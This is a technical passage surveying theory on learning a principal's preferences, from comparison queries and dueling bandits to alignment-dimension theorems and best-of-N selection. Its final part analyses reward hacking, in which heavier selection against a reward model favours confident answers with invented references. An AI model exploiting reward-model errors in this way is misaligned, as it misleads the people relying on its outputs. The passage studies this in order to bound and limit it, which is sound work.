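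A short list of runs, or *trajectories*, can represent a whole policy, like the two possible road journeys to the airport. Shao and colleagues prove that d + 1 trajectories are always enough, with suitable weights that sum to 1. The weighted average of the trajectories' scores then exactly equals the policy's outcome vector, so a principal with linear utility gives the same answers about the weighted trajectories as about the policy itself.

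Such a set exists because of Carathéodory's theorem. With two objectives, each run is a point on a plane, and the policy's outcome vector is an average of all the points. Any such average lies inside or on the edge of a triangle whose corners are three of the points, so three runs are enough.

The algorithm builds runs one step at a time, because the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with their length. It starts with runs of one step and extends each by every possible next state. It then shifts weight between runs, keeping the average fixed, until at most d + 1 have any weight left. It repeats both operations until the runs reach full length.

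Single-run comparisons can favor the worse policy. Suppose one policy produces runs worth 0.62 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time, for an average of 0.558, while another always produces runs worth 0.6. The first policy wins 90% of single-run comparisons even though it is worse on average, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. This happens when each win counts as a vote for a policy. A chooser who records every run's scores can instead use the answers to estimate the weights, then compare the policies' averages.

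Showing the principal a random sample of runs is simpler than computing a weighted set, but the sample can miss rare events. If a car crashes in one run out of 1,000, a sample of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no crash. A principal who cares only about safety would see nothing wrong. If the crash rate is one of the measured objectives, a weighted set always includes crashes and gives them the right total weight. But the set preserves only averages, so a principal who dislikes unpredictability might answer differently depending on which runs the algorithm selected.

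### Ruling out policies the principal never sees

In *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) ask only about actual candidates and use the answers to eliminate others. For example, suppose the principal prefers A to B, and moving from B to A gains 0.3 on helpfulness and loses 0.4 on caution. That exchange must be worthwhile, so making it twice, which gains 0.6 and loses 0.8, is also worthwhile. Moving from C to A gains more (0.7) and loses less (0.7), so the principal must prefer A to C, and the chooser can drop C without asking about it.

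More generally, each answer shows that some difference between two outcome vectors has positive utility, so any sum of positive multiples of such differences does too. The last step in the example also relies on the weights being nonnegative, which Zilberstein and colleagues build into their version of the test.

The number of candidates this reasoning can eliminate depends on the candidate set's *conic dimension*, c, which is the length of the longest list that can be built under one rule. Candidates are added one at a time, and a new candidate can be added only if a full ranking of those already listed does not prove that the first candidate on the list is at least as good as the new one. When c is small, ranking a few candidates eliminates many others.

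In the *iterative sieving* algorithm, the chooser draws about 2c candidates at random and asks the principal for enough comparisons to rank them, which takes order c log c questions. The chooser keeps the top one, eliminates every candidate that the ranking proves to be no better than that one, and repeats with the rest. When only a few times c candidates remain, the chooser ranks them all.

On average, each round eliminates at least half the candidates. Suppose there are N candidates, each sampled with probability 2c/N, and the chooser works through them from best to worst. Whenever the sample includes a candidate that earlier sampled candidates could not eliminate, the list of mutually undecided candidates grows by one. That list never exceeds c candidates, so the expected number of candidates that earlier sampled ones could not eliminate is at most c ÷ (2c/N), or N/2. A million candidates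 therefore take about 20 rounds, and n candidates take on the order of c log c log n questions in total.

If policies are built from yes-or-no components and utility is a weighted sum of those components, this means that the number of comparisons grows only as the square of the number of components, apart from logarithmic factors, even though fifty components allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Working out which comparisons to ask for may still take exponential computing time. For an arbitrary list of outcome vectors, c can be large, and sieving may then be no better than going through the list.

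Zilberstein and colleagues turn sieving into a way of learning weights. They replace the candidate policies with a fine grid of hypothetical outcome vectors, all of length 1. Among vectors of that length, the one with the highest linear utility points in the same direction as the weights, so finding the best vector on the grid reveals the weights approximately. They also eliminate vectors that the ranking very nearly rules out, which keeps the relevant version of c down to order d log(1/ε). The estimate is within ε of the true weights after an expected number of questions of order

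d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

For six objectives and ε = 0.05, this formula gives about 930, while d log(d/ε) gives about 29. Both formulas omit constant factors, so they don't predict how many questions a person would have to answer, but sieving clearly has the weaker guarantee.

### Starting with cutting planes

The hybrid algorithm of Zilberstein and colleagues begins with a faster method that has no such guarantee. The chooser finds a central point in the region of weights that are still possible. It then asks the principal to compare two outcome vectors that would be equally good at that point and that differ in the direction where the weights seem most uncertain. The answer cuts the region through its centre.

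This usually shrinks the region quickly, but nobody has proved how many cuts are enough, and progress can stall when the chooser wants high accuracy. After making the cuts, the chooser can tell how accurate the estimate is from the width of the remaining region.

The chooser makes at most T cuts and stops early if the region is small enough. Otherwise it switches to sieving. Its first favourite is the grid vector that is best for the central weights, and it deletes every vector that cannot beat this favourite for any weights left in the region. It then combines the principal's rankings with the earlier cuts to delete more vectors. The true weights satisfy the constraints from both, so no deletion removes a vector better than the current favourite.

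The hybrid's proven bound is the sieving bound plus T, so its guarantee is slightly worse than that of sieving alone. The argument for using it is that it needs far fewer questions in simulations. The table compares the guarantees assuming answers have no errors apart from the precision limit η.

| Method | Order of comparisons | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Going through the list | n − 1 exactly | Best of n policies, for any utility |
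| Binary search (Ge and colleagues) | d log(d/ε) | Weights within ε |
| Benchmark policy (Shao and colleagues) | d log(d/η) | Regret of order d^(13/6) η^(1/3), in the variant |
| Sieving a list (Cohen-Addad and colleagues) | c log c log n | Best of n policies |
| Sieving a grid (Zilberstein and colleagues) | d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) | Weights within ε |
| Hybrid (Zilberstein and colleagues) | As for the grid, plus T | Weights within ε |

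Zilberstein and colleagues prefer the hybrid because it handled mistakes better in their simulations, although binary search has better bounds when the chooser can invent options freely. In a simple binary search, one wrong answer eliminates the half of the range that contains the true value, and later questions never return to it.

### Noisy answers

Sieving can also magnify small errors. In the example, the proof that A beats C used the preference for A over B twice. If B could be better than A by up to 0.1, then C could also be better than A by up to 0.1. This is twice the error, minus the 0.1 by which the move from C to A improves on two such exchanges. Zilberstein and colleagues limit this by rejecting any proof whose multiples add up to more than a fixed number M. If each preference in the ranking may be wrong by δ, an eliminated vector can be better than the favourite by at most Mδ,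 plus the usual tolerance. The stricter test eliminates fewer vectors, so the bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

Ge and colleagues deal with random errors by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. The number of repetitions needed rises steeply as the options get closer in utility. If the principal answers correctly 75% of the time, about 20 repetitions make the majority answer 99% reliable, but at 55% it takes roughly 540. This calculation assumes the answers are independent, but a person who hears the same question twice will probably remember their first answer. Repetition makes more sense when the answers come from different members of a large group.

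Errors can also carry information. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in utility, the chooser can infer the size of the difference from the error rate, but only if the chooser knows exactly how the error rate depends on that difference. Even records in which one option is always better on every objective can then help to reveal the weights.

Researchers study repeated noisy comparisons as *dueling bandits*. The chooser compares two of n options (called "arms") at a time, and each option has a fixed but unknown probability of beating each of the others. In *best-arm identification*, the chooser tries to name the best option with a failure probability of at most δ, using as few comparisons as possible. One definition of "best" is the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats each of the others more than half the time. This definition does not require a utility function,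 and the other options may even beat one another in a cycle. Some sets of options have no Condorcet winner, and the results below do not apply to them.

The direct way to confirm a Condorcet winner is to compare it with every rival. If it beats a rival with probability 1/2 + Δ, confirming this with error probability at most δ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons. If it wins only 51% of the time, that is on the order of 10,000 log(1/δ) comparisons for that rival alone.

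Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, show that comparing the losers with each other can identify the winner in far fewer comparisons than testing the winner directly. Suppose option 1 beats options 2, 3 and 4 only 51% of the time, while 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90% of the time. Leaving out log(1/δ) and constants, checking option 1 directly takes about 3/0.01² = 30,000 comparisons. But one defeat is enough to show that an option is not the Condorcet winner, and confirming a 90% defeat takes about 1/0.4², or six, comparisons for each option. Once options 2, 3 and 4 are ruled out, option 1 must be the winner, provided that there is one.

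The chooser also has to find an opponent that clearly beats each loser. If s of the n options beat a given loser by a margin of at least Δ, finding one takes on the order of n/(sΔ²) comparisons. The algorithm looks for a strong opponent for every remaining option, scores the option on that contest and on its weaker results against the other remaining options, and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. It repeats this until one option is left, and if the evidence is too weak to confirm that option, it starts again with twice the comparison budget. Saad and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can in general do the search with fewer comparisons, because any of the pairs could be the informative ones.

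The new method doesn't reduce the number of comparisons when the principal's choices follow a utility function and the principal makes fewer mistakes as the difference in utility grows. Every other option then loses most often to the best one, so comparing the best option directly with the others is already close to optimal. The new method is more useful when the answers come from a group, because majority preferences can be circular even if each member's preferences are consistent.

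A chooser who only needs a near-best policy can often stop well before identifying the best one. At w = 1/2, B is worth 0.60 and A 0.55. If the principal picks B over A 55% of the time, telling them apart takes on the order of 400 log(1/δ) comparisons, but choosing A by mistake would give a regret of only 0.05.

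## Proofs about which reward classes allow a good response to be selected

A deployed assistant answers too many prompts for its principal to compare candidate responses to each one. But the principal can label responses to a sample of earlier prompts as good or bad, and the chooser can try to learn from those labels how to select responses to new prompts. Hanneke and colleagues prove exactly which reward classes make such learning possible when every response is either good or bad.

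### The setting and the theorem

As before, the true reward function belongs to a known class R, and coverage holds, so the reference policy produces a good response with probability at least γ. To gather training data, the chooser draws m prompts at random and samples a *slate* of k responses to each. The principal marks the good responses in each slate. The chooser then receives a new prompt from the same source, samples another slate and must select one response without further help.

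The class R is *alignment learnable* if some method can meet any target the chooser sets for γ, the error rate ε and the failure probability δ, using a finite slate size k and a finite number of training prompts m. Meeting the target means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the selected response is good with probability at least 1 − ε. For a given target, the same k and m must work for every reward function in the class, every distribution of prompts and every reference policy that satisfies coverage.

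Whether a reward class allows a good response to be selected depends on how it rates pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward class *shatters* a set of these pairs if, for every way of picking one response from each pair, the class contains a reward function that rates all the picked responses good and all the others bad. The *alignment dimension* is the size of the largest set of pairs that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest set.

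For example, suppose one prompt asks for a summary, which can be short or long, and another asks for a program, which can come with or without comments. The class below shatters both pairs.

| Reward function | Short summary | Long summary | Program with comments | Program without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | good | bad | good | bad |
| r₂ | good | bad | bad | good |
| r₃ | bad | good | good | bad |
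| r₄ | bad | good | bad | good |

If the principal marks the short summary as good and the long one as bad, the true function is r₁ or r₂, and the chooser still doesn't know whether the principal wants comments. Without r₄, the class has alignment dimension 1, and a principal who prefers long summaries must want comments.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that a class of reward functions is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. Every finite class is therefore alignment learnable, because shattering d pairs takes at least 2^d reward functions. For example, a class of a million functions has an alignment dimension of at most 19.

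Some infinite classes qualify too. Suppose the principal has a linear utility over d measured scores and counts a response as good if its utility is within some tolerance of the best possible for that prompt. The alignment dimension is then at most d, because a good response always has a higher weighted sum than a bad response to the same prompt, and weighted sums of d scores cannot order more than d pairs of responses in every possible way. The theorem therefore covers selecting near-best responses under linear utility, provided the principal can say which responses are near-best.

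### Why simpler methods fail

One approach is to learn the reward function from the labels and then select the response it scores highest. The *VC dimension* is the classical measure of how hard it is to learn a function that labels things good or bad. Here, it is the size of the largest set of prompt-response pairs that functions in the reward class can label in every possible way. Learning to predict the labels is possible exactly when this number is finite.

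Hanneke and colleagues give an example in which the VC dimension is infinite but selection needs no training data. To illustrate, suppose a help-desk assistant can answer a question directly or refer the customer to a member of staff. Referral is always good, so the assistant can select a good response without training data by always referring. Direct answers can be good or bad in any pattern across questions, so the VC dimension is infinite, and labels on earlier questions don't help predict whether a direct answer to a new one is good.

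The alignment dimension is 0 because no reward function in the class rates a direct answer good and a referral bad. The chooser selects a referral if the slate contains one. If the slate contains only direct answers and at least one response is good, the direct answer must be good.

Learning the reward function first can fail here. A function that fits all the training labels may rate direct answers as good for every new question. It then gives both responses a 1, so the chooser could select the direct answer every time, even if the principal always rejects it.

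A sensible rule for ties would fix the problem in the help-desk example, but another example shows that the difficulty is more general. Suppose an assistant can write eleven versions of a reply, numbered from the most cautious to the boldest. For each prompt, the principal accepts every version up to some limit from 1 to 10, which varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. The reference policy produces the version at the limit and the next bolder one equally often. If the limit is 4, for example, it produces versions 4 and 5 equally often.

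A chooser who rates all eleven versions as good or bad before seeing the slate can do little better than guess. Suppose the chooser rates versions 1 to 5 as good and the rest as bad. This rating distinguishes the two versions in the slate only when the limit is 5. For the other nine limits, both versions have the same rating, so the chooser tosses a coin and picks the wrong one half the time. If all ten limits are equally likely, the chooser fails 45% of the time. No other fixed rating does better, and with more versions the failure rate approaches one half.

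The alignment dimension is again 0, since no principal in the class accepts a bolder version while rejecting a more cautious one. Selecting the most cautious version succeeds whenever the slate contains a good response. A graded score that falls as boldness rises would also work. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a graded score first is enough for every class with a finite alignment dimension.

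*Pessimism* is more careful. The chooser keeps every reward function that fits the training labels and rates at least one response in the new slate as good, then selects a response that all the remaining functions rate as good. With the eleven versions, the chooser selects the most cautious one in the slate.

But sometimes no response is good under all the remaining functions. Suppose that for one unknown question on the help desk, the roles are reversed, so a direct answer is always good and a referral may be bad. The alignment dimension is now 1. Any new question that was not in the training data might be the exception. Only the referral is acceptable under some of the remaining functions, and only the direct answer under others, so pessimism rules out both.

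Yet the chooser can do well with a simple rule, referring the customer unless the labels have shown that referral is bad for this question. If the exceptional question makes up a share q of all questions, the probability that it is missing from m training questions and then comes up is q(1 − q)^m, which is at most about 0.37/m. With 100 training questions, that is under 0.4%, assuming each training slate contains both responses. Pessimism fails because it requires certainty about each new question, when the chooser only needs to be right on nearly all of them.

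### Learning to compare, then holding a tournament

The general method learns to compare responses instead of rating them. For each reward function, Hanneke and colleagues define a comparison function that takes a prompt and two responses. It returns the good response if exactly one is good, and is undefined if both are good or both are bad. The VC dimension of these comparison functions equals the alignment dimension, because both measure the largest number of response pairs for which the class can produce every combination of answers.

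*Partial concepts* are functions that can be undefined on some inputs. According to *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023), Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran proved that a class of partial concepts, like a class of fully defined functions, is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

For training, the chooser picks one random pair of responses from each slate and discards the pair if both have the same label. If the reference policy gives a good response 20% of the time, 32% of pairs are usable. Training therefore needs only two labelled responses per prompt, not a whole slate.

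The core of the learning algorithm is a *one-inclusion graph*. Given n usable pairs and one new pair, the algorithm lists every pattern of answers that the class allows on all n + 1 pairs and links two patterns if they differ on only one pair. When the training answers fit two linked patterns, a fixed rule chooses between them to guess the answer to the new pair. If the VC dimension is d, there is a rule that would make at most d wrong guesses in total if each of the n + 1 answers were hidden in turn, whatever the true pattern is. Each pair is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a wrong guess is at most d/(n + 1). Further steps turn this bound on the average error into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ.

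For a new prompt, the chooser holds a round-robin tournament. The comparator judges every pair in the slate, the winner of each comparison gets one point, and the chooser returns a response with the most points.

Choosing the response with the most pairwise wins selects a good one if the slate contains at least one good response and the comparator prefers the good response whenever it compares a good one with a bad one. Suppose the slate has B bad responses. Each good response beats all of them, so it has at least B wins. Each bad response loses to every good one and can beat only the other B − 1 bad ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. Every response with the top score is therefore good. With two good responses and three bad ones, the good ones have at least 3 wins and the bad ones at most 2. It doesn't matter how the comparator judges two good or two bad responses, or whether its verdicts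 form a cycle.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and the chooser accepts an error rate of 5%. The proof allots 2.5% each to slates with no good response and to comparator errors.

- **Slate size:** k must be at least (1/γ) log(2/ε) = 5 × log 40 ≈ 18.4, so 19 responses are enough.
- **Comparisons:** 19 responses form 19 × 18/2 = 171 pairs.
- **Error per pair:** the 2.5% allowance for comparator errors, divided by 171, is about 0.00015. This limits the probability that a random pair is mixed and the comparator gets it wrong.

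The number of training prompts that the proof requires is, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant, of order

(k²/ε) (d + log(1/δ))

For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 94,000. Including the logarithmic factors raises it to about 4.9 million, still without the proof's unspecified constant. With a weaker reference policy, where γ is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the slate needs 185 responses and the expression grows about 95-fold. The proof shows that a finite amount of data is enough, but these figures do not indicate how much a real system would need.

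The tournament turns the reference policy into a new policy, which samples 19 responses to each prompt and returns the winner. The new policy gives a good response at least 95% of the time, even if the reference policy does so only 20% of the time. The 95% is an average over prompts, so all the failures could fall on one kind of prompt.

The same mathematics could apply to choosing a whole policy. Each "prompt" would describe a principal and a job, each "response" would be a trained policy, and the labels would come from earlier principals. The chooser would need labels from many earlier principals, and the descriptions would have to include whatever makes their preferences differ.

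### Tournaments with a ready-made comparator

A chooser who already has a comparator can skip the training. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, have a language model generate N answers and then judge pairs of them in a knockout tournament. They assume that on every mixed pair, the model picks the good answer with some probability p above one half. It judges each pair K times and the majority decides. The probability that the final winner is bad is at most

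(1 − γ)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ e^(−2K(p − 1/2)²)

The first term is the probability that none of the N answers is good. The second comes from following one good answer through the tournament and switching to its opponent if it loses to another good one. This path includes at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, and the exponential bounds the probability of losing a given match to a bad answer. With 19 answers, γ = 0.2 and p = 0.8, judging each pair 30 times keeps the sum of the two terms below 4%. The 18 matches take 540 judgements.

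Repeating judgements removes only random errors. If the model consistently picks a bad answer over a good one, more judgements make the wrong result more certain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring p to exceed one half on every mixed pair makes the assumption fragile. They also analyse a league, which scores each answer by its average win rate against random opponents. The league works despite some consistent errors, as long as the model can generate good answers with a higher average win rate than every bad answer.

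A comparator trained on the principal's labels can also make consistent errors, but the theorem limits how common they are. With a ready-made comparator, the chooser must assume that its judgements match the principal's. This assumption is plausible for exam questions with an agreed answer, but much less so when principals disagree about what counts as good.

### Why an infinite dimension rules out selection

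Hanneke and colleagues show that a finite alignment dimension is necessary by constructing a case in which the training labels almost never help. They take a large set of shattered pairs and toss a coin for each pair to decide which response is good. Because the class shatters the pairs, it contains a reward function that matches the tosses. They set up the prompts and the reference policy so that every response in the shattered set is equally likely overall. For every prompt, half of the sampled responses are good on average, so coverage holds with γ = 1/2.

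The training data contain mk responses and so reveal at most mk coin tosses. If there are at least 4mk² pairs, the probability that a new slate contains any response from a revealed pair is at most 1/4. When it contains none, the labels give no information about which of its responses are good, so whichever response the chooser selects is bad with probability 1/2. The average error rate is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Since this is an average over the coin tosses, at least one reward function in the class gives an error rate of at least 3/8.

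With 1,000 training slates of 19 responses each, the argument requires 1,444,000 shattered pairs. A class with an infinite alignment dimension shatters sets of any size, so no finite number of slates and responses per slate is enough.

For finite dimensions, the argument gives only a weak lower bound of d/(4k²) training prompts. With d = 10 and k = 19, that is less than one prompt, whereas the tournament proof requires tens of thousands or more. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how many prompts are actually needed.

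### Learning from one correct answer per prompt

Many training sets contain one good answer to each prompt and no bad ones. Developers use such demonstrations in *supervised fine-tuning*, which usually trains a model to make the demonstrated answers as likely as possible. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study when a learner can produce good answers from this kind of data. Their learner writes its own answer instead of selecting from a slate, so it needs no reference policy or coverage. They assume a finite reward class but allow any number of good answers per prompt.

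Maximising likelihood can fail to select a good answer. Suppose there are 20 possible answers and two possible reward functions. The true one accepts 11 answers and its rival accepts 10, with only one answer in common, which the demonstrator always gives. If the learner models the demonstrator as picking uniformly at random from all the good answers, the common answer has probability 1/11 under the true function and 1/10 under the rival. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival, however many demonstrations the learner sees. The learner then picks at random from the rival's ten answers, nine of which are bad.

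The method that works keeps a weight for each reward function, starting at 1. For each training prompt, the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it and then sees the demonstrated answer. It never finds out whether its own answer was good. It updates the weights as follows:

- If a function rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight drops to zero.
- If a function accepts both answers, its weight stays the same.
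- If a function accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.

The total weight never grows. The learner chose the answer whose accepting functions had the most total weight, so the functions that accept only the demonstrated answer weigh no more in total than those that accept only the learner's answer. Doubling their weight therefore adds no more than the update removes. The true function's weight doubles with every mistake and never drops. It cannot exceed the initial total, |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. For a million reward functions, that is at most 19 mistakes, regardless of the number or order of prompts.

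A simple majority vote among the functions that still fit the data can do far worse. Joshi and colleagues construct classes on which the vote makes about |R|/2 mistakes.

To get a policy for new prompts, the learner runs through m training examples once and then answers each new prompt with the weights from a randomly chosen stage of that run. The error rate is of order log|R|/m, where |R| is the number of reward functions in the class. With the proof's constants, a class of a million reward functions requires about 5,300 demonstrations for a 5% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, and doubling the size of the class adds only about 220. If the demonstrator sometimes gives bad answers, the learner can still nearly match the demonstrator, but the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√m in the worst case.

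Requiring a finite class is a serious restriction in practice. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating a neural network with N 32-bit parameters as a class of at most 2^(32N) reward functions. By the same calculation, a network with a billion parameters would require about 7 trillion demonstrations. The basic algorithm also stores a separate weight for every function, which is impossible for a class of that size.

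### Infinite classes and other kinds of feedback

Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, extend the result to infinite classes. They study a game in which the learner answers prompts one at a time and gets feedback after each answer. The feedback may be one good answer, one good answer plus whether the learner's own answer was good, or the full set of good answers. For each kind of feedback, they define a dimension from every way an opponent could choose the prompts and feedback. They prove that this dimension equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee over a long enough game.

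More informative feedback never increases this number, and for a finite class R it is at most log₂|R| in all three cases. If it has a finite value D when the learner sees one good answer per prompt, then, ignoring logarithmic terms, about D/ε demonstrations are enough for an error rate of ε. But D can be infinite even when learning from random examples is easy. The standard example is an unknown cutoff on a continuous scale, where an opponent can keep asking about points closer and closer to the cutoff.

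Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, find exactly which reward classes are learnable from randomly drawn demonstrations when each prompt has at most ℓ good answers. Several reward functions may accept all the demonstrated answers, so the learner has to find answers that all of these functions accept. The overlap of a group of reward functions accepts only the answers that every function in the group accepts. A reward class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the class of all overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its functions is learnable from full sets of good answers.

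Demonstrations can be much less informative than full sets. If the number of possible answers is finite and the condition holds, the number of demonstrations needed is at most of order ε^(−ℓ), up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. With three good answers per prompt, halving the error rate can therefore take eight times as many demonstrations, compared with about twice as many examples when each example is a full set.

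One of their examples also shows that it matters a great deal whether the chooser must select from a slate. The example has three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. For every prompt, most reward functions in the class accept answer 1 and either 2 or 3, and the choice between 2 and 3 can follow any pattern across prompts. One other function always accepts 2 and 3 but never 1.

If a learner sees all the good answers to a single prompt, it knows whether answer 1 is good and can then give the same good answer to every prompt. It cannot tell whether answer 1 is good if it sees only demonstrations of answers 2 and 3. Giving answer 1 may then always be wrong, but if answer 1 is good, guessing between 2 and 3 is wrong half the time.

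This class has an infinite alignment dimension because its functions can accept 2 and reject 3, or the reverse, in any pattern across prompts. Suppose the reference policy produces only answers 2 and 3, equally often. Coverage holds, but a chooser limited to its slates can do no better than guess on new prompts, even with full labels. A chooser who could write answer 1 would always be right. An infinite alignment dimension therefore shows that selection can fail for some reference policies, but the principal's preferences may still be possible to satisfy.

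The table compares the amounts of data that the proofs call for. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

| Result | Training data | Condition on the reward class | Number of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanneke and colleagues | Labelled responses from the reference policy | Alignment dimension d is finite | dk²/ε |
| Joshi and colleagues | One good answer per prompt | Finite | log\|R\|/ε |
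| Pour and colleagues | One good answer per prompt | Number of forced mistakes D is finite | D/ε |
| Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues | One good answer per prompt | At most ℓ good answers per prompt, finitely many possible answers, and overlaps of dimension d | dε^(−ℓ) |

### Graded rewards, preferences and missing reward functions

The alignment theorem covers only rewards of 0 and 1, which suit tasks such as writing a program that must pass a fixed set of tests. But a chooser who can run the tests on every new response doesn't need to learn a selector. The theorem is more useful when checking is possible during training but too slow or expensive afterwards, for example when an expert has to read each response.

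For graded rewards, a cutoff can classify near-best responses as good, as in the linear example above. The principal must then judge each response against the best possible one, which they may never have seen. The theorem also treats all bad responses alike, so the 5% of failures may include harmless mistakes or disasters.

Developers more often ask people which of two responses they prefer. The answer does not show whether either response is good, because the preferred one may only be less bad. For this kind of data, Hanneke and colleagues propose a different goal of producing a response that the principal would nearly always prefer to a fresh one from the reference policy, but they leave the problem open. One difficulty is stating that the reference policy is good enough without a fixed line between good and bad. Work on best-of-N selection, which returns the response a given reward model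 scores highest, usually does this by comparing the reference policy with a better one.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is in the class and that every label is correct. Pour and colleagues show how badly a learner can do without the first assumption when it sees only one good answer per round. Their example has one prompt with three possible answers and a class of three reward functions, each accepting a different pair of answers. In each round, the demonstrated answer is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3.

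Suppose no function in the class fits the truth exactly. There are three possible answers, and each is demonstrated in a third of rounds. When the demonstrated answer is 1 or 2, both of these are good and 3 is bad. When it is 3, only 3 is good. The function that accepts 1 and 2 therefore gives the correct set of good answers in two thirds of rounds. Answering 3 is wrong two thirds of the time, while answering 1 or 2 is wrong one third of the time. But the demonstrations would look the same if 1 or 2 were the answer to avoid. Any learner must give at least one of the three answers a third of the time or more, and that answer may be the one to avoid. The learner's error rate is then at least 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, which is 1/9 worse than the best function's error rate of 1/3, however many demonstrations it receives.

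Better feedback removes the problem. Pour and colleagues give a method for a learner that sees the full set of good answers after each round. On average, it makes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 more mistakes in total than the best function in this class, however long the game lasts. If the learner instead sees one good answer and is told whether its own answer was good, the number of extra mistakes per round shrinks towards zero. This holds for any class in which an opponent can force only finitely many mistakes when the true reward function belongs to the class. A chooser who doubts that the reward class contains the principal's true reward function should therefore ask the principal to judge the system's own answers, and not rely on demonstrations alone.

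## Proofs about selecting with an imperfect reward estimate

Developers usually train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly the principal would rate a response. In *best-of-N sampling*, the chooser draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this method needs no further training and works with almost any model. Unlike the proofs of Hanneke and colleagues, those below start from a finished reward model and concern how much harm its errors can do.

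### How a rare error takes over

Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of response to a prompt. The flawed kind might be a confident, well-formatted answer with invented references.

| Kind of response | Share | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 79.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right about 999 responses in 1,000. But best-of-N returns a flawed response whenever the sample contains one, which is more likely with larger samples.

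| N | Chance of returning a flawed response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

The true reward peaks at N = 21 and then falls sharply. The predicted reward keeps rising, from 0.90 at N = 20 to 0.96 at N = 1,000, so a chooser who sees only the predicted reward sees steady improvement. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or overoptimisation.

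### Regret bounds for best-of-N

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss for a single prompt using two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error, ε², averaged over the reference policy's responses. In the example, ε² = 0.001 × 1² = 0.001, so ε is about 0.032.

The other is the *coverage coefficient*, K, which measures how hard it is to imitate some better policy, the *comparator*, by sampling from the reference policy. K is the average, over the comparator's responses, of the ratio of a response's probability under the comparator to its probability under the reference policy. A comparator that gives only the good responses in the example makes each of them five times as likely, so K = 5. Regret here means the comparator's average true reward minus that of the selected response.

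Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has some loss in the worst case. For any method and any achievable K of at least 16, there are true and predicted rewards, with mean squared error at most ε² between them, for which the method's regret is at least ¼√(Kε²) against some comparator whose coefficient is at most K. The reward model may be wrong about exactly the responses that make the comparator good, and sampling more responses does not correct those errors.

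For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, and N sufficiently large compared with K, they prove that regret is at most a constant times

K log(1/ε)/N + √N ε

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average scoring error on the selected response is at most √N ε. At N = 100, selection raises the share of flawed responses from 0.1% to nearly 10%, so the average error is just under 0.1, within the bound of 0.32.

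With the best N, the bound is of order (Kε² log(1/ε))^(1/3). For fixed K, this shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the unavoidable loss shrinks like ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger. Huang and colleagues show that a better proof could not close this gap, because for every N there is a problem with a small K on which best-of-N does no better than order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They also construct problems in which regret grows in proportion to √N.

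Best-of-N does better if the comparator makes no response much more likely than the reference policy does. Let K be the average ratio of a response's probability under the comparator to its probability under the reference policy, and let K∞ be the largest such ratio. Setting N to about K∞ log(1/ε) reduces regret to order √(K∞ ε² log(1/ε)), which nearly matches the unavoidable loss when K∞ is close to K. In the example both are 5, and the formula gives N = 17, which is near the true peak.

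But K∞ can be far larger than K. Suppose a comparator gives one response 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the reference policy gives them 50% and 0.001% of the time. The ratios are about 2 and 1,000, so K∞ is 1,000, but K is about 12.

### Limiting how far selection can go

The number of draws in best-of-N determines both how widely the chooser searches and how much they trust the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call *inference-time pessimism*. It aims to return each response y with probability

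π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the response's probability under the reference policy, r̂(y) is its predicted reward, and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The chooser sets β, and a higher value keeps the result closer to the reference policy. The method has two steps:

1. Draw N responses and use their scores to estimate λ.
2. Go through the responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its score's excess over λ, and return the first one accepted.

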